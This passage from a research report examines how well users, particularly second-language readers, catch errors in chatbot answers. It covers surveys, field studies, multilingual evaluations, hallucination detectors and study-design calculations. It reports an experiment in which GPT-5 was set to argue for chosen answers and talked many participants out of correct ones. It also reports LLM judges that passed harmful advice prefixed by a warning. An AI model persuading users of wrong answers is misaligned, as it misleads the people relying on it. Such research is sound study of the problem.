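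The aids' usefulness also changes when users are checking a chatbot's answer. If the man taking warfarin asked for his English answer in his first language, he would probably understand the word for "haemorrhage" and might start to doubt the advice. But an accurate translation would repeat the advice that ibuprofen is generally fine, and translating it back into English couldn't reveal the error. A question-answer table comparing a chatbot's answer with a page it cites might expose a misquoted dose, but it couldn't help if the page was wrong or the chatbot cited nothing. None of these experiments tested the table for that purpose.

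Picinini and Castilho suggest that their method of judging a text without an original could suit AI-generated text. It would work best for errors that can be detected from the text alone, such as contradictions. But many false statements in chatbot answers are like the mistranslation of a "steep" mountain ridge as "incredible", which makes sense to anyone who doesn't know the right word.

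## Surveys, field studies and reported harm

Surveys and conversation records can show how much people trust chatbots and how often they seem to check the answers, but they rarely show how often users accept wrong ones, because in ordinary use often nobody knows which answers are wrong. Researchers running an experiment do know, because they wrote or checked the answers themselves.

### Trust and checking in 47 countries

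*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 people for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025 and included at least 1,000 people in each country. The table shows average trust in AI for some of the countries, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Trust in AI | Has had AI training | Has a university degree (in the sample) |
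|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 5.3 | 71% | 78% |
| India | 5.2 | 64% | 87% |
| China | 5.0 | 64% | 76% |
| Singapore | 4.3 | 45% | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 3.9 | 27% | 50% |
| United States | 3.8 | 28% | 56% |
| Australia | 3.6 | 24% | 44% |
| Netherlands | 3.6 | 24% | 39% |
| Japan | 3.5 | 21% | 57% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 31% | 35% |

These scores aren't specifically about chatbots, because the researchers randomly assigned each person to questions about generative AI, AI that helps doctors, AI that helps employers choose staff, or AI in general. Someone could trust a hospital's diagnostic software and still doubt ChatGPT.

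In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites the first figure as evidence that 66% of employees rely on AI output without verifying it, which may overstate the problem. When Gillespie and colleagues break down careless use by age, income and training, they include people who do it only "rarely". If they counted the 66% the same way, it includes people who check almost everything.

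Rates of checking in individual countries are harder to find. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY in which 27% of users in Germany said they verify AI-generated content, compared with just under a third of users overall. The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures don't show whether Germans check more or less than employees elsewhere.

### Why country, income and experience are poor substitutes for proficiency

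Average trust is 5.3 in Nigeria and 3.6 in Australia, although governments and universities in both countries work mainly in English. Each average also combines people with very different language skills. Respondents could answer in English or a native language of their country, and among those who chose English, one might be at level B1 and another at C2.

The samples from emerging economies contained too many university graduates. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education. But adjustment can't supply the missing answers of people who couldn't read the questionnaire, and low proficiency matters most for them.

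Using income as a proxy for English proficiency could be misleading. High earners were the most likely to report careless or inappropriate use of AI at work (70%), even after the researchers accounted for how often people used it. If high earners in a country also tend to have better English, anyone using this proxy might wrongly conclude that good English makes people careless.

Experience with AI has no consistent relationship with trust. People in emerging economies use AI more than people in advanced economies, and trust it more. But in the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to report careless use (63% vs. 46%), but also more likely to say they usually engage critically with AI (53% vs. 40%).

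In the survey, employees who trusted AI more tended to engage with it less critically, after the researchers accounted for AI literacy and other factors. If trust differs between language groups in the same country, how carefully they check AI output may differ too. The survey's breakdowns cover age, income, education, training and occupation, but not first language or proficiency.

### Errors that people remember

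Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 68% said they had encountered a false answer, 18% said they hadn't, and 14% weren't sure. About half said such errors hadn't changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss of trust. For some, the loss probably came from the questionnaire, which included an example of a false answer. One of them wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

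The 18% may have received few false answers or noticed few. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a survey, which is a serious problem for comparing language groups. If second-language readers miss more errors, they will remember fewer, and their chatbots will appear more accurate.

### Health workers judging advice in Hindi

A field experiment in India recorded how people responded to wrong answers. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan. These workers, called ASHAs, are local women who support maternal and child health. Most in the study had no university degree, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model. Each looked at mock WhatsApp conversations in which a chatbot answered an ASHA's question, then said whether she would follow the advice. All the material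 was in Hindi, and a researcher read the instructions aloud.

On questions with a clear answer in official training, such as when to give a baby a tuberculosis vaccine, the ASHAs followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth, they followed 61.7% of the incorrect answers.

How the chatbot presented its advice made a much larger difference. The researchers wrote each answer in four styles, and the counts below are calculated from their percentages.

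| Source of the advice, as presented | Correct advice followed (clear questions) | Wrong advice followed (clear questions) | Wrong advice followed (harder questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 9 of 11 | 10 of 18 | 8 of 15 |
| Most ASHAs in the area | 13 of 15 | 8 of 14 | 12 of 15 |
| A fellow ASHA's experience | 9 of 12 | 18 of 20 | 16 of 16 |
| Health department guidelines | 19 of 21 | 1 of 11 | 1 of 14 |

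The official style made the ASHAs better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just warier, because they still followed nearly all of its correct advice. On the clear questions, their sensitivity (d′) was about 2.6 with the official style and 0.8 with no source. The counts are small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the contrast between the official style and the fellow ASHA's story is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall figure of 58.7% also depends on how many wrong answers came in each style. With equal numbers, it would have been about 53%.

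Some ASHAs said the formal tone made them slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. That may work only for people who know the guidelines. A patient who has never seen them might believe a false statement about what the health department recommends. The ASHAs also liked the official style least, and one complained that its long paragraphs were hard to read. Someone reading such prose in a second language might not understand it well enough to doubt it.

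In the experiment, ASHAs with an average of 15 years' experience accepted more than half of the wrong answers in a language they work in, so users don't have to be reading a second language to miss most errors. The experiment can't show whether the ASHAs would have caught fewer errors in another language. The researchers recorded their age, education and experience, but not their first language or reading level.

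### What users type after an answer

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) looked for signs of doubt in real conversations. A language model classified 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support, as in "What is your source?", or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

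This rate doesn't measure how often users caught errors, because the researchers didn't determine which answers were wrong. A user who checked a website and found that the chatbot was right would also appear to have accepted the answer without checking. Someone who gave up on the chatbot and left doesn't appear in the data. Doubt was also concentrated in certain conversations. Among those with at least five relevant replies, the most sceptical tenth had a doubt rate of about 71% or more.

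Biswas and Lin analysed only conversations in English, and they don't break down their results by first language or proficiency. Some users were presumably writing in a second language, but Biswas and Lin don't identify them.

The answers often made checking difficult. About 32% referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The program that detected these references was often wrong, and the saved conversations may lack links that users saw. Even after a correction for the program's false positives, references to authority outnumbered web addresses by about 16 to 1. The ASHAs could compare a claim about official guidelines with their training, but a user who knows nothing about the subject and gets no link has to search from scratch, possibly in a second language.

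### Language learners and wrong corrections

People who ask a chatbot to correct their English often can't judge whether its corrections are right. For *RECIPE4U*, Han, Yoo and colleagues (2024) recorded a semester of conversations between GPT-3.5 and 212 students on English writing courses in South Korea. The students edited their essays in 351 of the exchanges.

One student accepted a chatbot's correction of "a more less passive life" to "a less passive life", but ignored its correct suggestion to put "a" before "computer science student", apparently because it seemed minor. In another conversation, the chatbot recommended a comma after "violent", a word that wasn't in the essay. The student replied, "I don't know where I wrote the word 'violent'".

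That error was easy to catch because the student could check the essay, much as Spanish speakers in the museum experiment could check the original message. A false rule about commas would have been harder to catch. The researchers didn't count how often students accepted wrong feedback, so these examples show only that learners can catch some errors and reject some good advice.

Another student asked in English about grammar, got an unsatisfactory answer, and disputed it in Korean. A study limited to English messages would miss this objection and could make second-language users seem more accepting of chatbot answers than they are.

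### Unequal access to ways of checking

In *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people, including interpreters and caseworkers, who help Spanish-speaking patients with limited English use the US health system. The researchers showed them storyboards of imagined AI tools, such as translators and chatbots. No patients took part, so the interviews are evidence of the problems that experienced helpers expect, not of how often patients catch errors.

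The helpers mentioned unstable access to technology, low literacy and worries about revealing sensitive information. Huang and colleagues cite research in which patients with limited English had less access to technology than other patients and made less use of video appointments and online patient portals. Someone with an unreliable connection may be able to ask a chatbot a question but not read other websites to check the reply.

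Users can also check a chatbot's answers by asking other people, if they can reach them. One ASHA in Rajasthan said she usually calls another ASHA when she has a question, but she rarely has a phone signal at the rural childcare centre, and her supervisor is often several kilometres away. Another, who was new to the job, met other ASHAs only once a month. The helpers in the US saw a risk that AI tools would reduce contact between people. If a chatbot replaces an interpreter who would have questioned its advice, the patient loses a safeguard, even if the chatbot is usually right.

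The availability of sources also differs by language. In the EBU's news study, answers in English were more likely than those in other languages to include at least one link. An experiment that gives everyone a fast connection and plenty of time would therefore hide some of the inequality between language groups.

### From error to harm

One well-known case involves translation software rather than a chatbot. In 2017, the Guardian reported that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after he wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook and the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours.

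In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that a US court had rejected a Pashto-speaking refugee's asylum claim. Her written statement seemed to contradict her interviews because a translation program had changed "I" to "we", which implied that other people had been with her. Officials acted on the translation without anyone comparing it with the original, and the refugee, who knew what the original meant, had no chance to correct it in time.

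In *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-documented US case that Biswas and Lin cite, the court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted rulings invented by a chatbot. Weak English had no apparent role. The error came to light because the opposing lawyers and the judge tried to find the rulings. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice at home usually has no opponent with a reason to check it.

Language barriers can also make the consequences of an error worse. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 study of US hospitals in which medical errors were more likely to physically harm patients with limited English than other patients. The study supports the claim that errors can be more dangerous for these patients, but it predates chatbots and so can't show whether AI causes more errors.

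### How good medical translation is now

Anyaegbuna and colleagues also cite a 2024 comparison of translated discharge instructions for children. ChatGPT and Google Translate did about as well as professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese, but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole.

Researchers tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 by having each model translate 22 English documents about vaccines and cancer into eight languages and then back into English. A program scored how similar in meaning each result was to the original, with 1 as the maximum. Spanish averaged 0.954, Haitian Creole 0.955 and Tagalog 0.950. The researchers found no significant difference between the languages with the most text online and those with the least.

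Two other measures did show a gap between languages. Scores comparing the translations with professional ones averaged 0.879 for the languages with the most text and 0.837 for those with the least. The four models' translations also agreed with one another least in Haitian Creole. The back-translation score varied more by document type than by language, averaging 0.984 for cancer information and 0.919 for vaccine sheets.

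These scores do not measure error rates. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that a similarity score can miss an invented dose, or a change from "do not take" to "take", because the rest of the text still matches. No bilingual clinicians checked the translations, and the documents were standard public leaflets, which the models may have seen in training. The results suggest that recent models usually preserve the general meaning of such leaflets, even in Haitian Creole. They are much weaker evidence that the models can accurately translate a doctor's hurried note, or avoid a single wrong word that could harm someone taking warfarin.

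### The US requirement for human review

US federal rules from 2024 require a "qualified human translator" to review machine translations of critical medical documents. The rules implement Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care. In October 2024, the US health department said that in urgent cases staff may use a machine translation first, as long as a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. Anyaegbuna and colleagues describe the review requirement as current in their 2026 paper.

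The review requirement suits cases where a nurse gives a patient translated instructions that the nurse can't read, because it brings in someone who can compare the two texts. But it applies only to health organisations, so a patient who pastes the same instructions into a chatbot at home gets no review. Comparing the texts also wouldn't reveal false medical advice that was already in the English original.

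Human review can also delay or prevent access to information when there are few qualified translators, which is more likely for less common languages. Anyaegbuna and colleagues ask whether rules based on measured performance might balance safety and access better. They say their data can't justify relaxing human review, and they call for tests of whether patients understand the translations.

### Why few reports don't mean little harm

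A harmful error enters the public record only if someone notices it, connects it to a chatbot and reports it. People with weaker English may be less likely to do each of these things. Even when they report an error, they may not mention their first language unless they suspect it mattered.

In an invented example, chatbots cause 1,000 harmful errors among fluent users and 1,600 among the same number of second-language users. Fluent users eventually notice 40% of these errors, trace half of those to the chatbot, and report 10% of those they trace, which makes 20 reports. Second-language users notice 20%, trace half and report 5%, which makes 8. Second-language users therefore experience 60% more harmful errors but file 60% fewer reports. If only one report in four mentions the user's first language, a researcher looking for cases among second-language users would find two.

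## How evaluations can take users' language into account

People rarely report harmful errors, so counting reports can't show which language groups are at greater risk, but controlled evaluations could. Developers and governments already test models in several languages, but these tests don't include the people who read the models' answers.

### What developers and governments test

Developers publish some results by language in system cards, the reports they release with new models. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with outside researchers on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. GPT-4o improved on reading comprehension and reasoning in these languages and narrowed the gap between them and English. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the results are mainly an example of what a system card can report.

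Governments have cooperated on a larger exercise through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The network began in November 2024 and now concentrates on the science of evaluation under a new name, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

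*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise meant to build a shared way of testing how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The participating institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about matters such as privacy, crime and intellectual property, and their annotators judged whether each response was acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, and all were within roughly 10–15% of the English results.

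A response could be acceptable without being true, so these figures aren't rates of factual error. The annotators also noted false or meaningless content, which was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. One Telugu prompt was about the family of a man in Yokohama. The reply described him as a film star, then switched to English and placed the actress Reese Witherspoon in Reykjavik. A Telugu speaker would notice something was wrong, but the exercise didn't test whether users would notice subtler errors.

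### When the graders are weaker in some languages

Evaluators have to decide which answers are wrong before they can measure how often users catch them. Human graders can be scarce. Jin and colleagues could recruit only one medical annotator for Hindi. In the joint exercise, most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking, and annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Even so, when an English response and its counterpart in another language got different verdicts, the cause was a real difference in content more than 80% of the time.

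Many evaluations save money by having another language model grade the answers. Vij and colleagues compared one such model's judgments with those of the human annotators. The judgments differed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Kiswahili, they differed on no more than 5%.

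The judge therefore wasn't simply worse in languages with less text. The comparison is uneven, because some languages were tested on only some of the prompts, and Cantonese lacked the category that caused the most disagreement elsewhere. Different people graded each language, so a high figure could partly reflect stricter annotators.

Many disagreements were about standards rather than facts. The judge often accepted a response because it opened with a warning, even when harmful advice followed. A judge with an answer key might do better at grading facts, though the Cantonese reviewers found this judge overconfident about whether an unfamiliar poem was real.

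An unreliable judge can hide a difference in a chatbot's accuracy between languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of its English answers are wrong and the judge detects 90% of those errors. In another language, 15% are wrong and the judge detects 60% of the errors. In both languages, the judge also marks 2% of the correct answers as wrong. The reported error rates would be 10.8% in English (9% + 1.8%) and 10.7% in the other language (9% + 1.7%).

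Something similar may have happened in an earlier exercise by the network. In the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*, the automated results looked fairly comparable across languages, with some outliers, but people who knew the languages found errors in those results. Evaluators can account for such errors by having people grade a random sample of answers in every language, then using those grades to correct the automated judge's totals.

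### Error detectors in lower-resource languages

A developer could also run a program that flags answers likely to be wrong. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked whether such detectors fail in the same languages as the models they monitor. They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One kind of detector was a small classifier that read the model's internal activity as the model began to answer. The others sampled several answers to the same question and measured how much they varied.

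The detectors' performance fell less across languages than the models' accuracy did, especially on questions about capitals. On those questions, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to about 26% in Urdu. The AUROC of a classifier trained in each language, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, fell only from 79% to about 70%. The two declines were closer in size on multiple-choice science questions, where accuracy fell from 61% in English to about 42% in Bengali and AUROC fell from 80% to about 65%.

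Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is easier because it is a yes-or-no decision, while a model writing an answer has to choose from a large vocabulary at every step. That explanation is plausible, but the classifiers also needed examples in the right language. The table shows average AUROC on the capitals questions for another version of the classifier, which read a different part of the models' internal activity. The last row is approximate because it comes from rounded percentages.

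| Training data for the classifier | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same language | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| All five languages | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 |
| English only | 63 | 54 | 56 | 52 |

A classifier trained only on English was almost useless in Urdu, where it scored close to chance (50). A developer that tests such a classifier only in English would miss this.

A detector that catches the same share of errors in every language still leaves more errors in languages where the model makes more. If it flagged 70% of the errors in both English and Urdu, about 7 in every 100 English answers would contain an unflagged error (0.23 × 0.30), compared with 22 in Urdu (0.74 × 0.30). The actual gap may be smaller, because some of the Urdu "errors" may have been correct names with a different spelling. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained the expected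 name. This rule matched human judgment in more than 95% of the English cases they checked, but only about 88% of the cases in other languages.

### Who takes part in reliance experiments

Experiments on reliance observe users, but some include only native English speakers. For the last of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues recruited people in the United States whose first language was English. Participants discussed reasoning questions with either a human adviser or GPT-5, and the adviser argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. GPT-5 persuaded participants in 83% of conversations, and human advisers did so in 65%.

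GPT-5's messages were typically about four times as long as the human advisers', and conversations lasted at most five minutes. A reader with intermediate English might find a long, fluent argument impressive or might not have time to follow it, and the experiment can't show which.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) required all 120 participants to be native English speakers. A friendly chatbot told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in it about equally, but people trusted the chatbot more if it had corrected itself (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other groups). In these corrections, people were asked to explain their reasoning and then shown evidence against it, which is harder to follow in a second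 language.

Excluding second-language readers makes sense when a study isn't about language, because misunderstandings add noise to the results. Two papers show that a finding about "users" may come entirely from people reading their first language, though two are too few to show how common this exclusion is.

### A study that would measure the gap

A better study could recruit Polish speakers whose English ranges from A2 to C2, together with first-language English speakers. Everyone would judge answers in English, and the Polish speakers would also judge answers in Polish. If the Polish speakers with weaker English caught fewer errors in both languages, something other than their English, such as education or haste, would explain part of the difference. Spanish and English would be a better pair for separating the effect of working in a second language from the effect of English, because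 researchers could recruit plenty of Spanish speakers learning English and English speakers learning Spanish.

Two sets of answers would be useful. The first would contain the same answers in both languages, with bilingual experts checking that the translation preserved the errors. Any difference in how many errors readers catch would then come from the readers and the sources available to them. The second would contain a current chatbot's own answers in each language, with their original errors, and would show how large the difference is in practice.

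Researchers could base the task on the one in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), in which 199 people received six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. One wrong answer named Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins as the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror. People could question the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. About 28% visited no other source for any of the six questions.

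The extension gives a better record of whether people checked than asking them afterwards, but it put many people off. Most of those who began the survey left after reading about it, so those who stayed may not be typical. Installation instructions in a second language could drive away people with limited proficiency, whom a study of proficiency needs to include. Researchers could give all instructions in each participant's first language, or run the study in a laboratory where the software is already installed.

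Evaluations should also avoid telling people during the task whether their answers were right. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, an AI adviser that had been wrong on four questions in a row then tried to talk people out of a correct answer they had been very sure of. It succeeded 48% of the time when people had received no feedback, but only 21% of the time when they had learned the right answer after each question. Ordinary users often get no such feedback, so an evaluation that provides it would make them look better at catching errors than they are.

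For each answer, the study would record whether the person used it, which sources they opened, and what languages those sources were in. A short question afterwards would test whether they had understood the claim. This would help distinguish people who did not understand the claim from those who understood and believed it, and from those who doubted it but found nothing to check it against.

The results for each group should include the errors caught, the right answers rejected, d′ and the undetected-error rate (the share of all answers that are wrong and accepted). Half the answers in the experiment are wrong, so the undetected-error rate should be adjusted to match the chatbot's error rate in ordinary use. If 8% of its answers are ordinarily wrong, a group that catches half the errors has an undetected-error rate of 4%, and a group that catches 40% has one of 4.8%. Some participants should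 see a realistic mix with few wrong answers, in case frequent errors make people unusually suspicious.

### How many participants it needs

Suppose first-language readers catch 50% of errors and second-language readers catch 40%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. These choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard deviations on a bell curve. If each person judges one wrong answer, the calculation is:

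**people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385**

The study would need 770 people for two groups. Giving each person several wrong answers reduces this number, though not in proportion, because one person's judgments resemble each other. Yazan and colleagues found that some people checked everything and others nothing. If *m* is the number of wrong answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments, then:

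**people per group = 385 × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ] / m**

If each participant sees ten wrong answers and the correlation is 0.2, the study needs 108 people per group. Doubling the wrong answers to 20 lowers that only to 93, so recruiting more people soon becomes more useful than lengthening the test. Testing whether a 10-point gap in one language is absent in another takes about four times as many people in total, because it involves four groups and the uncertainty in each adds up.

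A small pilot would give a better estimate of the correlation. The study also needs a wide range of questions, because a gap measured on ten wrong answers might apply only to those ten.

### Translated questions or local ones

Translated questions make it easier to compare a model's performance across languages, but they can be unrealistic. For example, Datta and colleagues' question set includes "What is the capital of Irion County?", which refers to a county in Texas. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model answered correctly in English and German and incorrectly in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, but few Bengali speakers are likely to ask this question.

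Translation can also change a question or its right answer. Some translation programs the researchers tried turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future". In the joint exercise, one prompt was supposed to get the models to violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese reviewers, judging by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

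Local questions avoid these problems but may differ in difficulty. If Polish speakers catch fewer errors about Polish tax than English speakers do about football, the reason may be that tax is a harder topic. The EBU combined the two approaches, giving every broadcaster 30 common questions and letting each add its own. A study of readers could do the same and report the two sets separately, since a gap that appears only with translated questions would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

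### Testing proficiency instead of asking about it

It is easy to ask people to rate their own English, but people may use different standards. Someone who works with fluent colleagues might choose "intermediate", while someone with the same ability who lives in a town with few English speakers might choose "advanced". People may also rate their speaking when the study depends on their reading.

Placing users in the wrong proficiency group makes a real gap look smaller. Suppose proficient readers catch 50% of errors and weaker readers catch 40%, but a quarter of the people in each group belong in the other. The measured rates would be 47.5% and 42.5%, which is half the true gap. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people, so a short reading test could easily cost less than recruiting the extra participants. The test should produce a score instead of just a pass or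 fail, because people with intermediate proficiency may be most at risk.

### Why average rates can't simply be multiplied

A simpler approach would multiply a chatbot's error rate from one study by the share of errors that users caught in another, much as Rathi and colleagues did for confident answers. This gives the wrong result if the questions chatbots get wrong are also the ones users find hard to check.

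In an invented example, half of all questions are easy and half are hard.

| Questions | Answers that are wrong | Errors that users miss | Answers with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Hard | 18% | 80% | 14.4% |
| Simple average | 10% | 50% | 7.4% |

Multiplying the chatbot's average error rate (10%) by the average share of errors that users miss (50%) suggests that users miss an error on 5% of questions, but the true figure is 7.4%. Most errors occur on hard questions, where users are more likely to miss them, so users miss 74% of the errors the chatbot actually makes. An experiment with equal numbers of easy and hard errors would put that share at 50%, which is too low.

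The mistake may be larger in some languages than in others. A fact with few sources in Hindi is hard for both a chatbot and a Hindi reader to find, while the same fact may have many sources in English. Evaluators can correct this by choosing wrong answers at random from those the chatbot gives in ordinary use, or by weighting each type of question by how many errors the chatbot makes on it.

### Objections to testing readers

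Paying participants is relatively inexpensive. Yazan and colleagues' participants spent about 20 minutes on six questions and earned £12.50 an hour plus small bonuses. At that pace, each person could answer 20 questions in about an hour, and paying 216 people would cost roughly £3,000. Recruitment fees, translation, proficiency tests and expert checking would probably cost more than the payments themselves, and the study would need repeating as chatbots change. A large developer could afford this, but a small research group working in ten languages would find it difficult.

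In languages with few speakers, researchers may be unable to recruit enough people even if they have the money. With only 30 people in each of two groups, ten wrong answers per person and the same correlation as before, they can reliably detect a gap of about 19 points but not one of 10. They could still publish the estimate with its margin of error, test the same people in two languages, or combine results from several small languages. Combining results would hide any differences between those languages, so the separate figures should be available too.

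A more serious worry is that reporting results by proficiency will encourage stereotypes. A developer might guess which users have weak English and give them simplified answers. This is risky, since labelling users "non-native" made one model much less accurate in an experiment by Reusens and colleagues. A difference between group averages is also a poor guide to how any individual will do. If one group catches 50% of errors and another 40%, many people in the second group will do better than many in the first. Developers can use the results without classifying anyone, by making answers clearer for everybody or letting users choose a simpler version.

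Developers could instead make chatbots more accurate in every language, which would require nothing of users. If users catch the same share of errors, halving the error rate halves the number they miss. For a language in which a chatbot makes several times as many errors as in English, improving the chatbot should probably come first.

Measuring accuracy alone wouldn't help developers understand the Polish engineer's situation, because she already uses the chatbot in English. A more accurate chatbot's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, perhaps especially for second-language readers. Testing readers would show whether this is happening and help developers decide whether to spend on accuracy or on features that make answers easier to check, such as links in the user's language or the question-answer tables that helped people judge translations.

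### Publishing results by language and market

The EBU has called on AI developers to publish their results regularly "by language and market". It represents broadcasters, which have a commercial interest in how chatbots use their journalism. But the proposal would be useful well beyond news, because a single worldwide figure can hide a chatbot's poor performance in a particular language.

Reporting results by market matters because people who share a language can need different answers. When Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, ChatGPT answered that he was mainly targeting Canada and Mexico. Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT, in Dutch, that the main target was the European Union. The difference may come from the chatbots rather than the markets, but a grader in one country could easily mark down an answer that suits another.

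Developers should publish enough detail for others to interpret their figures, starting with the number of answers. If 20% of the answers in a set as small as each of the EBU's have a serious accuracy problem, the margin of error puts the true rate between about 13% and 27%. Developers should also say whether the questions were translated or local, and how often human graders disagreed with any model used as a judge. The share of answers with a working link to a source in the user's language would show how easily users can check them.

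Results broken down by language would still miss the large group of people who use chatbots in a second language. The Polish engineer's conversations count as English, the language in which chatbots tend to do best, so the English results would hide any errors she fails to catch. A developer could begin to fill this gap by testing readers in a few of the largest second-language groups and publishing their results beside those of first-language readers.
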